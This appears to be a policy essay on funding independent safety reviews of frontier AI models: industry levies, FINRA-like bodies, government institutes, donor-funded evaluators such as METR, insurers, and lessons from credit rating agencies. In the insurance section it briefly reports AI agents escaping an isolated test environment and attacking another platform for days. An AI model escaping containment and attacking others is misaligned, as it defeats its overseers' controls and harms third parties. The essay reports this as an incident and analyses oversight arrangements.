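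The next Congress might revive the idea. Democrats won majorities in the November elections and will probably press for rules on the most advanced models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but Trump can veto their bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a Democratic framework that would require AI companies to obtain a public charter and pay fees to fund a federal authority that manages testing. Jayapal has not introduced the framework as a bill.

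### What to charge, and whom

A charge on capital spending grows with the AI industry, but it falls on whoever buys the equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so Microsoft and Amazon could owe more than the developers whose models most need reviewing. Thomas would instead charge the sellers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would cover foreign and openly published models that run on American machines, and it would make the system less dependent on any one developer. It would also raise the cost of computing unrelated to AI, such as the servers a hospital rents for its appointment system, unless the law separated AI work from other uses.

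Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission divides its costs among companies according to how many people in the EU use each service every month, then caps each company's bill according to its profits. The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) reports the charge as 0.05% of worldwide net income, but under Article 43 of the Act that figure is the cap, so the cap is zero for a company that makes no profit. Meta complained to Insurance Journal (2025) that loss-making companies pay nothing "even if they have a large user base", which leaves the others to pay more. Copying this rule for AI would be a serious mistake, since a company can lose billions while it builds the most capable models.

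Small firms need some protection, and a levy can burden them less than developer-pays. A thorough test of a model costs about the same whether its developer is a start-up or Google. Under developer-pays the start-up pays the full price, while under a proportional levy it pays a small share for the same review. Most of the proposals also apply only above a threshold. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which the Standards Body would define by benchmark scores. Thomas would start with models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models on the market reach.

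Thomas points out that the threshold decides both who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, so established companies would want to set it in their own favor. He would have the supervising agency set it. Even with a sensible threshold, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expects start-ups and open-source developers to find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers and security teams. A levy could pay for the review, but start-ups would still have to pay their own lawyers.

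### The European fee in court

TikTok and Meta challenged their first bills under the Digital Services Act, for 2023, and their dispute shows the kind of problem a levy on AI companies might face. To divide its costs among the platforms, the European Commission had to know how many people used each service. It counted users the same way for all the platforms, using data from outside companies, and attached the method to each company's fee decision.

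The EU's General Court ruled for both companies on 10 September 2025, in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel case brought by Meta. It objected to the procedure the Commission had used. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, explained that the counting method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a kind of EU rule that the European Parliament or the member states can block. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judges accepted that the Commission could use a common method.

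The court annulled the fee decisions but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could redo them properly. It found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, and the Commission did not have to return the money in the meantime.

The sums were small for such large companies. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Companies may well fight harder over a levy of $50 million, especially if it paid for tests that could delay a release. Legislators can remove some of the grounds for a lawsuit by putting the formula in the law itself. The European fee still held up better than a voluntary contribution would have, because the Commission kept the companies' money even though they won in court.

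### Whether the payers would control the fund

FINRA is the model for these proposals, but its record is also the best evidence against them. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokers who fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but that doesn't easily explain why FINRA labelled none.

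These complaints concern leniency towards an industry as a whole. A reviewer paid from a pooled fund need not fear losing any one client, but still depends on all of them together. FINRA collects from more than 3,000 firms, but if five AI developers paid equal shares into a fund, each would supply 20% of the fund's income, above the 15% warning level in Europe's audit rules.

The usual remedy is to put more outsiders than industry people on the board. FINRA's board, for example, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas wants a similar majority for AI, but he would require each candidate to win majority support among both the industry governors and the independent ones. He argues that this would produce independent governors whom companies respect. But it would also let the companies keep out anyone they feared, which seems to outweigh that benefit.

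Companies can also influence a board without sitting on it. According to Mint, a person briefed on Zuckerberg's call with Trump said that Zuckerberg urged him to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach, rather than asking him to drop the regulator.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose splitting the funding because they don't trust board seats to solve the problem. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, but none of their money would go towards deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. The split protects the most important decisions, but somebody else has to fund the standards, and donors and legislatures have their own reasons to withdraw.

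In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies should play only a narrow role beside public oversight. FINRA has the support of a strong public agency and nearly a century of securities law. An AI body would start with neither, so it would probably achieve less in its early years than FINRA's record suggests.

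### Withdrawal, free riders and antitrust

Nguyen and colleagues would have companies commit money for several years and tie it to model access in the same agreement, so that no company could quietly withdraw either one. This would suit a voluntary fund, though a company could still refuse to renew the contract. Thomas would write upper and lower limits on the assessment into law, as a percentage of spending on computing power. The lower limit would stop the industry from underfunding its own regulator. But he would also have the supervising agency approve the budget, so a hostile administration could cut it to the minimum.

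A voluntary fund also invites free riding. If four developers pay for a good supply of reviewers, a fifth benefits from the public's greater confidence in AI without contributing. Refusing to review companies that don't pay would punish only those that wanted a review. It would be better to compel developers, either through a levy or by making review a condition of selling in a large market. Hassabis would eventually make review such a condition.

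Pooled funding also raises an antitrust concern, because competitors who jointly fund a body, agree on its standards and perhaps coordinate a slowdown, as Hassabis's plan would allow, may look like a cartel. Koivula and Tlaie think independent management would help. Thomas wants Congress to create an exemption, and suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. Paying into a common fund seems much less risky than jointly deciding when models may be released. A levy that each company pays directly to a public body requires no agreement between competitors.

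### Reviewers with no reason to work hard

A reviewer paid regardless of what it finds, by a fund that can't easily judge its work, might run only a few standard tests. A developer that pays for its own review at least notices sloppy work, though it may not object to it.

Thomas expects rivalry between developers to help because different rules burden different developers, so some company will always want the regulator to enforce a given rule against the others. This is plausible for a rule that hurts one company more than its competitors, but not for one that burdens them all about equally, such as a longer testing period before release, because every developer gains if nobody enforces it. Thomas therefore adds a legal duty to enforce, with a supervising agency that could punish neglect or step in itself.

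Koivula and Tlaie would admit only assessors with a proven record, and would apply the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks each judgement. These rules would keep out incompetent reviewers but do less to make competent ones investigate thoroughly. A fund could do more by paying a second reviewer to repeat a sample of the first one's tests, and by giving more work to reviewers whose findings held up. It could also track the dangerous flaws that users and researchers discover after a release, and ask the model's reviewer why they missed them.

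## The case for public budgets, donors or insurers

Whether developers pay their reviewers directly or through a common fund, the money comes from an industry that would prefer mild reviews. Governments, donors and insurers can pay instead, but they have their own preferences. A government may want AI companies to invest in its country, a donor may already believe that AI is dangerous, and an insurer wants to collect more in premiums than it pays out in claims.

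### Government institutes

The public would bear most of the harm from an AI disaster, so it makes sense for taxpayers to pay for warnings. A government reviewer doesn't have to win its next contract from a developer. It can also use classified information that most private reviewers aren't allowed to see. For example, properly testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons requires people with security clearances who know the right answers. A legislature, unlike a donor, can give its reviewer a legal right to enter a company.

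| Body | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2026 | None of its own; it works through voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Its share of the European Commission's budget, including a tender of about €9 million in 2025 for outside technical help | The Commission can demand documents and access to models, and can fine developers |

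Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. It survived the change of government in 2024, but in February 2025 Labour renamed it and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it, told it to concentrate on national security and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An institute with that job will find it awkward to publish evidence that foreign regulators could use against an American company.

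Later in 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. An equally critical report on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much stronger test of CAISI's independence, because the administration is counting on American AI companies for investment and growth.

The American government can nonetheless be strict when it chooses. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve customers one by one. According to Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the decision reportedly came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, and the government had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. Hashim still thought the government was right to act. But without a written standard, a company can't tell whether it failed a safety test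 or fell out of favour, and a government reviewer has nothing to cite if a minister wants a different answer.

The European Union's AI Act does more to protect reviewers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the source code. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so the Commission has had little time to use them. The EU's code of practice also expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026).

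The usual objection to state review is low civil service pay. The British institute has advertised up to £145,000 for its most senior technical staff, which is generous by Whitehall standards, and most US federal scientists earn less than $200,000. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. Some people will accept less money for public service or access to secret information. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the British institute's chief scientist. But Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

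Governments can avoid their own pay scales by funding outsiders. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its supporters, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. But a grant doesn't give METR any legal powers, and the money comes from the same budget that ministers can cut.

### Who may give to METR

METR depends on donations. It grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. METR once said in a fundraising appeal that it would accept gifts from employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. This rule was loose, because a junior engineer may own valuable shares in the company, and if such donors had provided 40% of METR's income and stopped giving at the same time, METR would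 have struggled to replace it.

METR has since closed this route. *Why donate?* states that METR cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which also rules out gifts that an employee asks a charitable fund to send. The rule could cost METR a lot of money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, which could give its staff a great deal to donate, and some of them presumably care about the risks METR studies.

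METR accepts free tokens, the units of text in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models, and uses them for evaluations, research and its own engineering. There is little wrong with free use of a model during its evaluation, just as an inspector shouldn't have to pay to enter a factory. Free use for METR's own engineering is closer to a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy those tokens or do without them. METR discloses the practice but not the tokens' value, so outsiders can't tell how much METR would lose if a developer ended it.

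Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluators deserve compensation and that payment will help the field become an established industry. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It accepts the kind of payment that METR refuses, but its rule on separate grants is stricter than SecureBio's practice if a grant from the OpenAI Foundation counts as money from OpenAI.

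Until recently METR's income was modest. Its 2024 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists $13.6 million in contributions and $8.2 million in expenses. In October of that year METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. That award was larger than METR's recorded contributions for the whole year, so losing one such supporter could have hurt it badly.

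In August 2026 METR announced that it had secured $71 million in new commitments over six months, more than five times its contributions in 2024. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* annualises this to $142 million, which is misleading because donors may not give as much again and may pay their commitments over several years. Even $71 million is a large sum for a private reviewer, equal to most of what the British government gives its AI Security Institute in a year and about seven times CAISI's allocation.

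### The dispute over METR's ties to Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed admitting embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable one. Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack writer, claimed in a post on X that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success and called for a congressional investigation. The post drew nearly five million views.

Bass's argument depends on METR's link to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Bass says this was their foundation, Good Ventures, that the stake is now worth more than $7 billion, and that Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network of organisations that includes METR. Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, because the network would lose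 its money if Anthropic failed, and concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

Protos did not check the whole claim but set out some of the public record. Forbes had estimated that the donated stake was no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. The latest available tax filing for Good Ventures reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not mention Anthropic by name. Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", with no personal benefit to him. That answers a charge of greed but not Bass's charge, which was that the foundation's grantees benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

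Bass's argument is weakest on the connection between the foundation and METR. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. It does include pooled funds, one of them run by Longview Philanthropy, and ends with "many others", so an indirect connection is possible. But even if Moskovitz's money reached METR that way, it would put pressure on METR only if METR feared that one of its reports would lower Anthropic's value enough to shrink the foundation, and that the foundation would then cut its grants to the pooled fund. That is a much weaker threat than a client's power to cancel a contract.

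The personal ties are harder to dismiss. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Protos also quotes a critic who pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. Rules about donations can't stop a reviewer from going easy on friends and former colleagues, or from sharing their assumptions about which dangers matter.

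METR's conflict-of-interest policy addresses only part of this. It says METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". It also promises that METR will reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in the reports they affect. These disclosures would be more useful if they included how much each large donor gave and whether that donor owned shares in the company under review. METR's public list of supporters gives no amounts.

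METR's record offers some evidence against Bass's view. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and criticized a survey that a reviewer protecting Anthropic could have let pass. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and said that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

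METR's later finding is harder to interpret. In November, shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The estimate was awkward for Amodei, who had called for a slower pace, but it may have pleased investors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Bass could fit the estimate into his theory, since he thinks alarming claims about AI help Anthropic.

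His theory does raise a good question about donors, whether or not they own Anthropic shares. Many people who give to METR presumably do so because they fear an AI catastrophe, so a long run of reassuring results might persuade them to give elsewhere. METR has published at least one deflating result, a randomised trial in which experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. But a donor worried about losing control of AI has no obvious reason to mind that finding. A better test would be whether METR's funding survived a report that a major danger had receded.

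### AVERI's donors

Bass's complaint about money would apply more directly to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026. Kahn reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and non-executive current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage welcomed these employees as people who "would love to see more accountability", but METR's rule would bar donations from those who still work at the companies.

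The difference is easier to defend because AVERI campaigns for audits and studies what the standards should be, but does not audit anyone, so an employee's gift can't secure a more favourable verdict on a particular model. But standards determine how much audits cost and what auditors look for, and AVERI's other donors also have a stake in them. These donors include Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against AI failures. They all seem to want more auditing, so their money is unlikely to make AVERI timid about criticising developers, but it could make AVERI slow to notice that an audit scheme was expensive and not very useful.

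The circle of donors is also small. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both AVERI and METR. Rajiv Dattani, whom METR's 2024 filing lists as chief operating officer, co-founded the AI Underwriting Company.

### Why an insurer would want an honest review

Insurers have a more direct reason to care about accuracy, because they lose money when a reviewer is wrong. The Institute for Law and AI proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which the insurer would have to pay people harmed by the developer's system, up to the policy limit.

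Suppose an insurer sells a developer $500 million of cover and believes there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a full claim in any year. Its expected annual cost is $500,000. If the true chance is 1 in 50, the expected annual cost is $10 million, and a policy priced on the first estimate loses about $9.5 million in an average year. The insurer would gladly spend $1 million on a reviewer who could tell it which estimate is right. It also has no reason to pay for a review that exaggerates the risk, since it would then charge too much and lose the customer to a competitor.

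The insurer can act on what it learns by raising the premium, demanding a repair before the policy starts or refusing cover. If the law makes cover compulsory, a developer that every insurer refuses can't operate. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay the claims, whereas a lenient auditor usually risks only its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

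Insurers have paid for inspection before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it covered, and fire insurers backed the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s. Both dealt with accidents frequent enough for insurers to learn from their claims.

Insurers may also reach AI developers through the developers' customers. Kahn describes how an insurer selling business interruption cover to a large company could require an audit of the AI models the company relies on. Brundage told him that insurance was "certainly moving quickly". But mandatory insurance is the stronger proposal, because a voluntary market is unlikely to discipline the largest developers, which can afford to pay most claims themselves or to go without cover with unwelcome conditions.

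An insurer, however, has a commercial reason to keep its reviews secret, because it wants to know the risk before its competitors do. Outsiders might learn of a bad verdict only if the insurer cancelled the policy and the law required someone to announce the cancellation.

### Losses that nobody can price

Insurers are good at covering events like car crashes, which are frequent, mostly unrelated to each other and limited in cost. An AI catastrophe would be rare, with no clear limit on its cost, and the same flaw could affect every customer of a model on the same day. There are also no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is. If experts put the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the expected yearly cost of covering it is between $100 million and $100,000. An insurer quoting a price in that range is mostly guessing, and may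 prefer not to quote one. In late 2025 some American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies.

An insurer whose policy limit is $10 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. It will therefore pay for reviews that help it avoid a $10 billion disaster, but it has no extra reason to look for signs of a larger one. And no insurer would expect to pay claims after a catastrophe that killed most of its customers and staff. Insurer-funded reviews would therefore be weakest on the extreme dangers that worry METR's donors.

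Congress has dealt with a similar risk in nuclear power. American insurers would not sell enough cover for a serious reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability. Owners now have to buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and after a larger accident all reactor owners contribute to a shared layer that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that. Compulsory insurance has led to some outside review, because nuclear insurers inspect the plants they cover. But taxpayers or the victims would probably bear the worst losses, and a separate reviewer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, watches for accidents of that size.

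Supporters of insurance can reply that small failures often have the same causes as large ones. In July 2026, according to Business Standard, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, for several days. An insurer could understand this loss because it had an identifiable victim, a company responsible for the agents and a repair bill. If the insurer then demanded stronger isolation, that would also reduce the chance of a worse failure. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance against ordinary accidents, but it works less well for a hidden flaw that causes no small accidents first, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen.

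### Money, staff and staying power

Money limits outside review less than the size of the budgets suggests, because there are so few people to hire. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to recruit researchers despite having raised substantial funding, according to Business Standard, which put its staff at about 35. Earlier, METR had said that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Similar teams at five developers would take 30 people, leaving METR about five for its other research.

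AI developers are also hiring the people who might otherwise review them. Hashim notes that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas recently left academic jobs for developers, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Dean Ball, who had promoted private governance from outside the industry, joined OpenAI. Access attracts people as much as pay does, because many important facts are available only inside the companies.

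Conflict-of-interest rules further reduce the supply of reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for a developer and may still own its shares. Brundage told Kahn that he would build mixed teams, with people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. Such teams would spread the few specialists over more reviews, though somebody would still have to pay them enough to keep them.

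Donors can supply money fastest, because they need no new law and aren't bound by civil service pay scales. They can withdraw it just as quickly, and some of their wealth depends on the technology industry, so a fall in AI share prices could reduce donations and push developers to cut their own safety budgets at the same time. Government institutes have lasted longer than their critics expected. The British and American ones both outlived the governments that founded them, though each now has a narrower or different job. Compulsory insurance would last as long as the law requiring it, but insurers might leave the market after a large loss, when outside review would be most useful.

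A government reviewer is most vulnerable to pressure from ministers, especially when a bad verdict would embarrass a company they are trying to attract. METR needs donors to keep giving and developers to keep granting access. An insurer's reviewer has to satisfy an employer that wants accurate findings about the risks it covers but has little interest in other risks. In the EU, the Commission pays independent experts and can compel developers to give them access, but the experts would still need the Commission's approval to be reappointed.

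## Whether reputation can keep a developer-paid reviewer honest

Supporters of developer payment usually argue that concern for its reputation will stop a reviewer from softening its findings to keep a client. A developer gains little by hiring a reviewer that nobody believes, so a reviewer that lies for one client risks losing the income from all the others. Credit rating agencies made the same argument after the mortgage crisis, saying that deliberate laxity would have been too dangerous for them because their reputation was at stake (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009, *Rating the raters*). The argument holds only if a reviewer would lose more by getting caught than by offending the client.

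### When it pays to shade a verdict

Shading a verdict means softening it or leaving out a bad result. A reviewer that cared only about money would shade whenever

*chance that an adverse verdict loses the client × value of that client > chance of exposure × value of the whole practice.*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer has four clients who each pay $2 million a year, and it finds a serious fault in one client's model. If it reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that the client leaves, an expected loss of $1 million. If it softens its verdict, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and every client leaves, an expected loss of $0.4 million. The reviewer therefore expects to lose less by softening its verdict. With forty such clients, the expected loss from softening the verdict rises to $4 million, while the expected loss from reporting the fault is still $1 million,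 so the reviewer does better to report it.

| Clients paying $2 million each | Expected loss from an honest verdict | Expected loss from shading | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1 million | $0.4 million | Shading |
| 7 | $1 million | $0.7 million | Shading |
| 10 | $1 million | $1 million | Neither |
| 40 | $1 million | $4 million | Honesty |

When all clients pay the same fee, its size doesn't matter, and a reviewer earns more by being honest if the number of clients is greater than the first chance divided by the second (here 50% divided by 5%, or ten). So a cap on how much income may come from one client can be too high. A reviewer with seven clients would satisfy a 15% cap but would still gain by shading unless the chance of exposure rose above about 7%.

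The example also overstates the effect of reputation, because it assumes that exposure comes at once and destroys the whole practice. If exposure cost the forty-client reviewer only a quarter of its business, its expected loss from shading would fall to $1 million, and honesty would no longer have a financial advantage. If exposure came ten years later and the reviewer discounted future money at 10% a year, it would need 26 clients instead of ten to break even. The people who signed the report might also have moved to other jobs by then.

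A reviewer can lose its practice only once, however many verdicts it shades, so habitual leniency is more tempting than a single lie. A reviewer with twelve clients expects to lose money by shading one verdict. But if all twelve deserve a bad verdict, an honest reviewer expects to lose half of them and keep $12 million in fees. A reviewer that shades all twelve has about a 54% chance of escaping exposure and expects to keep about $13 million.

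Most reviewers aren't this calculating, and many would report a fault even if it meant losing a client. But developer payment also affects which reviewers stay in business. If some reviewers always tell the truth and others soften their findings, and developers prefer those who soften them, the honest reviewers will lose work even if nobody changes their behaviour.

### What assignment changes

A developer can't drop a reviewer after a bad verdict if a regulator or a fund chooses the reviewer. If this cuts the chance of losing the work from 50% to 1%, the expected loss from an honest verdict is $20,000, and even the reviewer with four clients does better by telling the truth. This is true even if the developer still pays.

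Assigning reviewers does much less to make them work hard. Suppose a thorough review costs the reviewer $1.2 million and a superficial one costs $0.4 million, for the same $2 million fee. If the chance of exposure is still 5% and $8 million is at stake, cutting corners saves $0.8 million against an expected loss of only $0.4 million. The chance may be even lower, since a reviewer who missed a fault can call it an honest mistake. If the fund secretly repeated one review in ten and dropped anyone who had cut corners, the chance of exposure would rise to about 14% and the expected loss to about $1.2 million, making thorough work more profitable.

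A developer could also get around an assigned reviewer by hiring a second one. In 2010, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider a plan under which a board would assign the agency that gives a complex security its first rating. Jeon and Lovo (2013) point out in *Credit Rating Industry* that issuers might keep shopping for supplementary ratings under this plan. An AI developer that received a harsh review from its assigned reviewer could likewise commission a more favorable one and cite it in a press release.

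### What the credit rating models add

After the mortgage crisis, economists built formal models of when a rating agency would lie. The model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) is close to the condition above. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency's examination gives it a signal that is usually right. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it decides to publish it. Issuers never buy a bad rating, so an agency that honestly gives one always loses its fee.

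The agency inflates the rating if the fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation. Investors can catch it only if the investment defaults. If the agency's signal is right 80% of the time and 10% of bad investments default, the agency has an 8% chance of being caught when it lies. It would then lie for any fee above 8% of the future profits it would lose if caught.

Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand rating agencies' incentives and ignore inflated ratings, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Trusting investors may do so because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on the results. An inflated rating earns money only from the trusting group, so agencies inflate more when that group is large. They also inflate more in booms, when fewer investments fail, and for clients that bring large or repeated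 business.

Competition between rating agencies makes things worse in this model. An issuer with two agencies to choose from has two chances of getting a good rating, and it can leave a bad one unpublished. For a wide range of assumptions, investors and issuers together do better with a single agency, which weakens the case for expecting competition to improve AI reviewers. But the model leaves out competition to invent better tests, which is the kind Hadfield and Clark care most about.

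Bolton and colleagues also examine a rule that issuers must pay upfront, whatever the rating. In their model this ends inflated ratings, but it ends ratings shopping only if agencies must also disclose every rating an issuer requests. California's SB 813, which CalMatters records as law since September 2026, similarly bars payment from depending on the verdict, but it has no such disclosure rule. Bolton and colleagues warn that upfront fees may weaken an agency's incentive to do careful work, so they also want someone to oversee its methods.

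Their result depends on what they call a "somewhat extreme assumption", that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. If investors often mistake a lie for bad luck, the agency has less to fear and will inflate ratings more often than the model predicts.

The economists Skreta and Veldkamp show that ratings can become inflated even if every agency is honest. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the problem appeared much later. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that securities had become more complex, so honest agencies disagreed more often and issuers gained more from shopping around.

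Suppose a model's true safety score is 50, and each honest reviewer is equally likely to score it ten points too high or too low. A single reviewer's score is right on average. If the developer hires two reviewers and publishes only the better score, there is a 75% chance that at least one score is too high, and the average published score is 55. With three reviewers it is 57.5. If the reviewers' errors were only one point, hiring two would raise the average by just half a point. Readers could correct for this by subtracting a few points, but only if they knew how many reviewers the developer had hired.

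Reviewers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, so AI looks more like complex securities than ordinary bonds. Requiring developers to publish every review they commission would remove much of the problem without changing who pays.

Mathis and colleagues model a rating agency's reputation over time and find that it keeps the agency honest only if enough of the agency's income comes from sources other than complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which an agency earns trust with accurate ratings and then profits from that trust by inflating them. A good record is therefore weak evidence that an agency will be honest once it has started to earn most of its money from a new and complicated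 product.

The credit rating business shows why it matters how many clients a reviewer's income comes from. According to Jeon and Lovo, the fee for rating a $200 million ten-year bond was about $80,000 to $100,000, while Moody's earned about $1.8 billion from ratings in 2007. Losing one such fee would have cost it roughly 1/18,000 of its ratings revenue. Mortgage securities came from far fewer clients. Bolton and colleagues cite an official sample in which twelve banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage deals. A rating agency could offend almost any company that issued ordinary bonds and lose little revenue, but offending one of those twelve could cost it a noticeable share of a very profitable business.

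Anthropic is paying Accenture for part of its embedded evaluation. Accenture earns nearly all of its money elsewhere, so in this model it should be a safer choice than a small specialist. But that other income gives it a reason to be honest only if a bad AI review would drive away its other clients, and a bank that hires Accenture to manage its software might not care. Accenture also has almost no reputation for AI safety work yet, so it has little to lose in that field.

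Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform, such as an exchange, stands between the issuer and the rating agency. This is close to a pooled fund that assigns reviewers.

### Payment by the people who rely on the verdict

If payment by the issuer is the problem, investors could pay the rating agencies instead, as they did until the early 1970s by subscribing to the agencies' rating books. Jeon and Lovo explain that agencies switched to charging issuers partly because fast photocopiers let other investors read the ratings without paying.

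Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, use a model where nobody can see how hard the rating agency works. They find that ratings contain more errors when the issuer orders them than when investors do. But investors order too many ratings, including some that cost more than the information is worth, and these ratings still contain more errors than they would if a planner acting for everyone ordered them.

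In the model, the agency makes an effort only if the payer links the agency's pay to whether the rating turns out to be correct, so that it earns nothing if a highly rated project fails. This is different from paying for a particular verdict, which nearly everyone wants to ban. Whoever pays for an AI safety review might hold back part of the reviewer's fee for two years and pay it only if nobody finds a serious danger that the reviewer missed. This would work well for faults that users find quickly, but a reviewer who missed a rare danger would probably still collect the money.

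The AI equivalent of an investor is probably a large customer, such as a bank that wants to know whether a model is safe to use. Customers could subscribe to a review service, but the photocopier problem would return, since one leaked report would serve everyone. Subscribers also couldn't give the reviewer access to unreleased models. And a bank would pay to learn whether a model leaks its clients' data, but have much less reason to pay to learn whether the same model helps strangers design a pathogen.

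### Verdicts with legal value

The economists Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation does lead agencies to give sound ratings, and that regulators' reliance on ratings did more damage than having issuers pay for them. American regulators had used ratings in their rules since the 1930s, and many institutions could hold certain bonds more cheaply, or hold them at all, only if an approved agency had rated them highly.

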